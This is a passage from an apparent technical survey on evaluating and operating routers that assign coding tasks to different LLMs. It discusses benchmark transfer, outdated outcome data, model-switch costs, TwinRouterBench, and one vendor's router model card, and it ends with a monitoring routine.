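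A router's average score can rise even when its score on one benchmark falls. On SPROUT, switching from text embeddings to a language model's internal state raised the nearest-neighbour router's average by 2.0 points but lowered its score on one benchmark, MuSR, by 3.5 points.

A confidence interval for either average usually reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. It is a poor guide to performance on a fifth benchmark, because four benchmarks are a very small sample of the kinds of coding work. Each fold also trains a different router, so the procedure tests a method of building routers rather than one particular router. A team will probably train the router it deploys on all four benchmarks, and can then test it directly only on another new benchmark.

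### Does a specialised router need to transfer?

A router only needs to handle the work it will be used for, so a team that only generates short functions loses nothing if its router fails on repository bugs. The light routers in CodeRouterBench did well on the kind of task they were trained for, and retraining them on agentic results would be more sensible than discarding them. Even a little relevant data can help, as it did with RouteLLM.

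The objection is sound as long as the claim about the router is equally narrow. A score on short tasks supports a claim about short tasks, but not a claim about coding in general. A specialised router should still be tested on a second benchmark of the same kind from another source, such as bug fixes from other projects. If it fails there, it has learned patterns specific to the first benchmark rather than how to route the kind of task it was built for.

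A specialised router also needs a rule for tasks its builder did not plan for. The safest default is to send them to the best fixed model. Similarity of wording is a poor way to identify these tasks, because similarly worded tasks often involved different kinds of work in these studies. Facts known before the task starts are more reliable, such as whether it comes with a repository or will run over many turns. In CodeRouterBench, sending every multi-turn task to Opus would have kept the light routers' savings on short tasks and scored 57.1% on the agentic ones.

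## Running the router live and keeping its data current

Most of the scores so far come from looking up recorded results. A lookup assumes that the models still perform as they did when the builder ran them, that new requests resemble the stored tasks, and that a model's result does not depend on what another model did earlier in the task. All three assumptions can fail once people use the router for real work.

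### Why a stored result can mislead

Providers sometimes update a model without telling customers, and they change their prices. OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-4o by about half in 2024, according to *ParetoBandit* (2026). To the authors' knowledge, no published router had been tested systematically against falling model quality or changing prices during use.

Real requests also contain less information than benchmark tasks. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers typed to coding agents with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and Pro. Of the real requests, 88% gave little more than a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. When Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests, the scores of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 points.

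The ranking of the models also changed, which matters for routing in a way that an equal fall in every score would not. Qwen3.7 Plus scored slightly higher than MiMo V2.5 Pro on the original descriptions (50.1% to 49.1%) and slightly lower on the sparser ones (43.5% to 44.0%), while costing two and a half times as much. A router that used only the original scores would have cost more to run for no measurable gain. The study left out the strongest current models, whose ranking may be more stable.

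An outcome matrix also covers only tasks that one model handled from start to finish. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) points out that each action in an agent's run changes the state from which later decisions start. A cheap model's early mistakes can therefore hamper a stronger model that takes over. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified with two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table covers tasks that the cheap model was still working on at the time of the switch.

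| Policy | Claude pair: solved | Cost per task | GPT pair: solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Strong model continues from the full record | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Strong model keeps only the code edits | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Strong model restarts from scratch | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

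A builder who replayed the Claude switch from a stored matrix would credit the router with the 79.2% Opus scored alone, ten points more than Opus achieved when it continued from Haiku's record. A cascade that restarts the task, like the one by Son and colleagues, avoids this error. Switching from the stronger model to the weaker one did less damage. Luna solved 81.0% of tasks after taking over from Sol, which solved 85.8% of the same tasks alone, but the switch saved only six cents per task.

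Switching models also changes the price of a step. Providers charge much less for text that the same model has recently processed and cached, so they charge full price for the whole transcript when a different model takes over. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) simulated caching on 600 published agent runs and found that 98.6% of input tokens could come from the cache, so a calculation that ignores caching overstates the cost about sevenfold.

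For example, Opus 4.6 costs $5.00 per million new input tokens but $0.50 per million cached ones. Gemini 3 Flash costs $0.50 per million new input tokens, a tenth of Opus's list price. Giving Flash one step in the middle of an Opus run still saves nothing on input, because Flash has to read the context as new tokens while Opus would read it from cache.

### TwinRouterBench: stored labels and a live test

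Yang and colleagues published TwinRouterBench in May 2026 to test routers that choose a model for each step. One part scores the router's choices against stored labels, and the other runs a coding agent live.

The stored part has 970 steps from 520 tasks. SWE-bench supplies 40 of the tasks and 336 of the steps. The other tasks involve calling software functions, answering questions from documents, summarising meetings and doing general agent work.

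Each label gives the cheapest of four price tiers that was good enough for the step. Yang and colleagues started from a successful run by a strong model (Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 for SWE-bench). They went through the steps in order, tried cheaper models and reran the task to the end each time. They accepted a cheaper tier if the task still passed in no more steps than before.

A reviewer checked 64 labels and found one that was too high. A label can also be too low, because a cheap model may have passed by luck. Yang and colleagues took one step from each of the five kinds of work and ran it three times. Four of the five steps failed in one of their three runs.

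A step passes if the router picks the labelled tier or a higher one, and a task passes only if all its steps do. For each kind of work, the saving is

saving = [Σ over passed tasks (top-tier cost − router's cost) − Σ over failed tasks (router's cost)] / Σ over all tasks (top-tier cost)

Suppose a router spends ten cents on a task that the top tier would have solved for a dollar. If the task passes, the user saves 90 cents. If it fails, the user loses ten cents, because they still have to pay the top tier to do the work.

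| Router | Steps passed | Exact tier chosen | Tasks passed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR-KNN (nearest neighbour, in-sample) | 91.9% | 78.8% | 84.7% | 56.2% |
| ClawRouter (rules) | 80.8% | 11.8% | 64.6% | 53.8% |
| UncommonRoute (rules) | 88.4% | 61.1% | 62.4% | 16.0% |
| Top tier for every step | 100% | 17.5% | 100% | 0% |

SR-KNN looks up the most similar step in the same collection it is scored on, so Yang and colleagues label it an in-sample upper bound.

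ClawRouter's calculated saving was almost as large, but its choices failed 38 of the 40 SWE-bench tasks. It picked the top tier for only 7 of the 168 SWE-bench steps that needed it. It lost 6.6% on SWE-bench and saved between 55% and 92% on the other kinds of work. Under a formula that ignored failures, ClawRouter would have ranked first, with a saving of 89.7% compared with SR-KNN's 85.0%.

Yang and colleagues did not run ClawRouter live, so its 38 failures are predicted from the labels. They did run the other two routers live, along with a version of UncommonRoute trained on the stored labels. The live test used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the router chose among four models at every step. The bill is the actual spending on models plus 60 cents for each unsolved task.

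| Policy | Solved | Model cost | Bill with failure charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UncommonRoute (trained) | 75 | $25.66 | $40.66 |
| SR-KNN | 75 | $55.61 | $70.61 |
| UncommonRoute (rules) | 73 | $172.56 | $188.76 |
| Opus 4.6 for every step | 74 | $54.73 | $70.33 |

The trained router cost 53% less than Opus alone. It also solved one more task, but that lead could easily be chance, and the test is too small to rule out that the router's success rate is five percentage points lower. Five more failures per 100 tasks would cancel the $29 saving if each failure cost more than about $5.80, and a developer's time to deal with a failed fix could easily cost more than that. The result is therefore strong evidence that the router lowers the model bill, but weaker evidence that it lowers the total cost.

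The stored labels were a poor guide to the live results. The rule-based UncommonRoute failed 39 of 40 SWE-bench tasks according to the labels but solved 73 of 100 live, at three times the cost of Opus. SR-KNN's 56% saving disappeared in the live test. The two tests used different tasks, and SR-KNN ran live with its default settings instead of the in-sample lookup. The labels are also stricter than real runs, because a single weak step counts as a failed task even though a live agent might recover from it.

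#### How the 100 tasks were chosen

Yang and colleagues began with the 120 tasks that appeared in two sets of live results. They removed 19 that also supplied stored labels, sorted the remaining 101 alphabetically, and took the first 100. The final set had 18 Astropy tasks and 82 Django tasks.

No test task supplied training labels, but the 19 removed tasks also came from Astropy and Django, so the trained router had probably seen steps from both projects. The test shows how the router handles new tasks from familiar projects but provides little evidence about other code. The result is also less certain than it would be if the same number of tasks came from more than two projects.

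### The coding router that needed new data

Experiential Labs' *coding-router* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of outdated results. The start-up, which sells cheaper model endpoints for agents according to Y Combinator's *Experiential Labs*, published two revisions of the router's model card in August 2026.

The router chooses a model and an effort setting. It predicts each combination's success from the most similar tasks in a stored bank and uses λ to weigh that success against cost in dollars. If no stored task is similar enough, it falls back to Claude Opus 5 at high effort.

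The original bank used published results from June on DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks from 91 repositories according to Epoch AI. Experiential Labs then ran ten model settings on all 113 tasks. One of them, luna_max, had a published score of 0.946 but scored 0.687 in the new runs, where Opus 5 scored 0.951. Based on the June figures, there was little reason to pay for a stronger model.

A 26-point drop is too large to be chance. Experiential Labs attributes it to outdated results, but the card does not show whether the model changed or whether the new harness or grading lowered its score. Either way, the published figure was wrong for the system the router would run in.

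Version 1.1 replaced the June results with new ones. On held-out repositories, the router scored 0.928 and Opus scored 0.951, a difference of −0.023 with a 95% interval from −0.066 to +0.025. Opus cost 1.42 times as much as the router (interval 1.25 to 1.65).

That saving disappeared in ordinary use. Every stored description was at least 471 characters long, so the short requests people typed during interactive work did not resemble any of them, and the router sent them all to Opus.

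Version 1.2 added 65 LiveCodeBench tasks and 32 short everyday requests, such as small bug fixes and questions about a repository. The table compares version 1.2 with always using Opus on held-out tasks, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Source | Opus 5 | Router | Router minus Opus | Opus's cost divided by router's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 (0 to 0) | 6.0 (3.5 to 9.5) |
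| LiveCodeBench | 0.997 | 0.961 | −0.036 (−0.100 to +0.004) | 6.0 (3.8 to 8.9) |
| DeepSWE | 0.926 | 0.908 | −0.018 (−0.070 to +0.048) | 3.8 (2.7 to 5.4) |

Experiential Labs calls the quality results "statistical parity", but the intervals include losses of ten points on LiveCodeBench and seven on DeepSWE. Both policies passed all the everyday requests, so those requests are too easy to reveal a difference. The company also dropped 27 hard LiveCodeBench tasks from the bank because too few models had results on them.

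Part of the larger saving comes from the company raising λ from 0.005 to 0.10, which is equivalent to cutting the charge for a failed task from $200 to $10. It chose the new value for a traffic mix that it assumed, rather than measured, to be half everyday requests.

#### Selection optimism and a possible overlap

The card also shows how much selection optimism inflated an earlier result. On the June data, the training method scored 0.9484 when the company chose the training checkpoint and λ separately for each of six data splits, but 0.9353 when it used one choice for all six. The best fixed model chosen on training data scored 0.9336, so the method's lead shrank from 1.5 points to 0.2. Using one choice for all six also cost less, at $50 per split instead of $60, so some of the drop may reflect a different trade-off between quality and cost.

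Another problem with the LiveCodeBench row in the table is that the test may include tasks used to train the router's encoder, which turns requests into embeddings. Experiential Labs trained the encoder on results from 76 LiveCodeBench tasks and kept it in version 1.2. The card does not state whether any of those tasks appear in the later test.

If they do, the encoder learned from results on some of the tasks used to compute the score, even though the company kept those tasks out of the stored bank during the test. Comparing problem IDs would show whether this happened. Until someone does that, the LiveCodeBench row is not a clean held-out result. The other two rows do not have this problem.

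### A routine for a live router

#### Rerun part of the matrix

The builder should run a fixed sample of tasks on every current model before launch and at regular intervals afterwards, using the live system's harness. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) recommends replaying the same prompts across models because this distinguishes a bad routing choice from a change in a model.

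Running about 30 tasks gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as luna_max's, if the old and new results differ on 30% of tasks. Detecting a five-point fall takes about 620 tasks if 20% of the results change between runs. A small sample can therefore catch a serious fault but not a gradual decline.

The builder should take costs from actual bills rather than list prices. In LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark*, a mid-priced Gemini model cost 14 times as much as the cheapest one and answered fewer questions correctly (63 of 90, against 81). Its list price understated the real cost because it generated so many hidden reasoning tokens. If only a price changes, the builder can recalculate costs from the stored token counts without rerunning the models.

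The router needs some results from a new model before it can use that model. *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026) found that 16 observations of a new model were enough for its router to do better with that model in the pool than without it. For a coding agent that solves about 70% of tasks, 16 results give an estimated solve rate with a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the builder should treat this early estimate cautiously.

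#### Run the whole system, then test it on private tasks

The next test runs the router and agent together, with real switches, caching and retries. It should compare the router with the best fixed model in the same week. The builder should also test the exact version that will go live, because the full-precision and compressed versions of Experiential Labs' encoder led to different choices on 2 of 20 test requests.

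Commercial routers need this test too. In October 2026, *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* tested six of them in 14 settings. None beat a random mix of two well-chosen models at the same cost. The paper used single questions and answers, so routers might do better or worse on long coding tasks.

A shadow test then shows what the router would do with a team's own requests. The router records which model it would choose for each request, while the team's usual model does the work. These records show the likely cost and the share of requests each model would get, but not whether the chosen model would have succeeded. To find that out, the builder has to run the chosen models on a sample of the tasks in a copy of the repository.

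InstaLILY's *Every merged PR is a benchmark* describes building such private tests from a company's own repositories and past code changes. The builder should use the developer's original request wherever possible. A description written after the fix may contain details the agent would not have had, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest such details would raise the scores.

After the shadow test, the router can handle a small random share of real requests. Even after a full launch, the builder should keep sending some requests to other models at random. Otherwise, the new data will cover only the models the router already picks.

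*Lodestar* (2026) describes a related problem in a router that assigns requests to servers. Its predictions were accurate on held-out data but became much less accurate once it controlled the traffic, because its choices changed the servers' speed. A model router's early choices in an agent's run also change the state it sees later, although model quality does not depend on traffic in the same way.

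#### Fall back to a strong model on unfamiliar requests

When Garg and Sagtani tested their router on medical questions, which were unlike its training data, its accuracy at picking the right model fell from 78.7% to 39.2%. The router sent 621 questions to a model that was too weak and only one to a model stronger than necessary. Falling back to a strong model guards against the first kind of error, which is the more harmful one.

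The threshold for falling back needs its own validation data. In LiteLLM's test, the looser setting sent 38% of requests to the strongest model and saved 58%, while the stricter one sent 52% there and saved 48%. Quality was similar at both settings.

Similarity scores can barely separate coding requests from unrelated ones. In Experiential Labs' checks, coding requests scored between 0.47 and 0.70, while a request about a wedding scored 0.467, just below the fallback threshold of 0.470. The builder should therefore track how often the router falls back as well as the similarity scores. A fallback rate near 100%, as with version 1.1, means the router is saving nothing.

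#### Watch each type of task and decide when to refit

For each type of task, the team should track the share of tasks sent to each model, the cost per solved task, the fallback rate and the share of patches that developers accept without major changes. An overall average can hide a failure on one type of task, just as ClawRouter's savings on other work hid its losses on SWE-bench.

Moslem and Kelleher list changing requests and an outdated model pool among the main ways routers fail. The builder should therefore set a date for the next refit and name events that would bring it forward, such as a new model version, markedly worse results when the sample is rerun, or a sharp rise in fallbacks. Experiential Labs says models drift monthly, so a monthly check is a reasonable starting point. Each refit needs a fresh test, and the team should keep the previous version ready in case the new one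 does worse.

A router that learns from live feedback can update itself between refits, as *OrcaRouter* does after starting from a stored matrix, but it may still choose models poorly. In the October test of commercial routers, Orca's adaptive router did worst, 10.5 points below the random mix. Feedback on code can also be slow and unreliable, because a faulty patch may pass review and cause trouble weeks later.

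These checks cost money too. Opus 4.6 cost 55 cents per task in the live TwinRouterBench test, so running 30 tasks on four models would cost at most about $66 if the other models cost no more per task. The trained router in that test saved 29 cents per task, so a $66 check would use up the savings from about 230 tasks. A team that runs fewer tasks than that between checks would do better to pick one model and review the choice occasionally. In *We built open OpenRouter that turns usage into a better model* (SilenN), a founder of Experiential Labs, which sells routing, writes that the conclusion is often to pick one model for a task and "just use it always".
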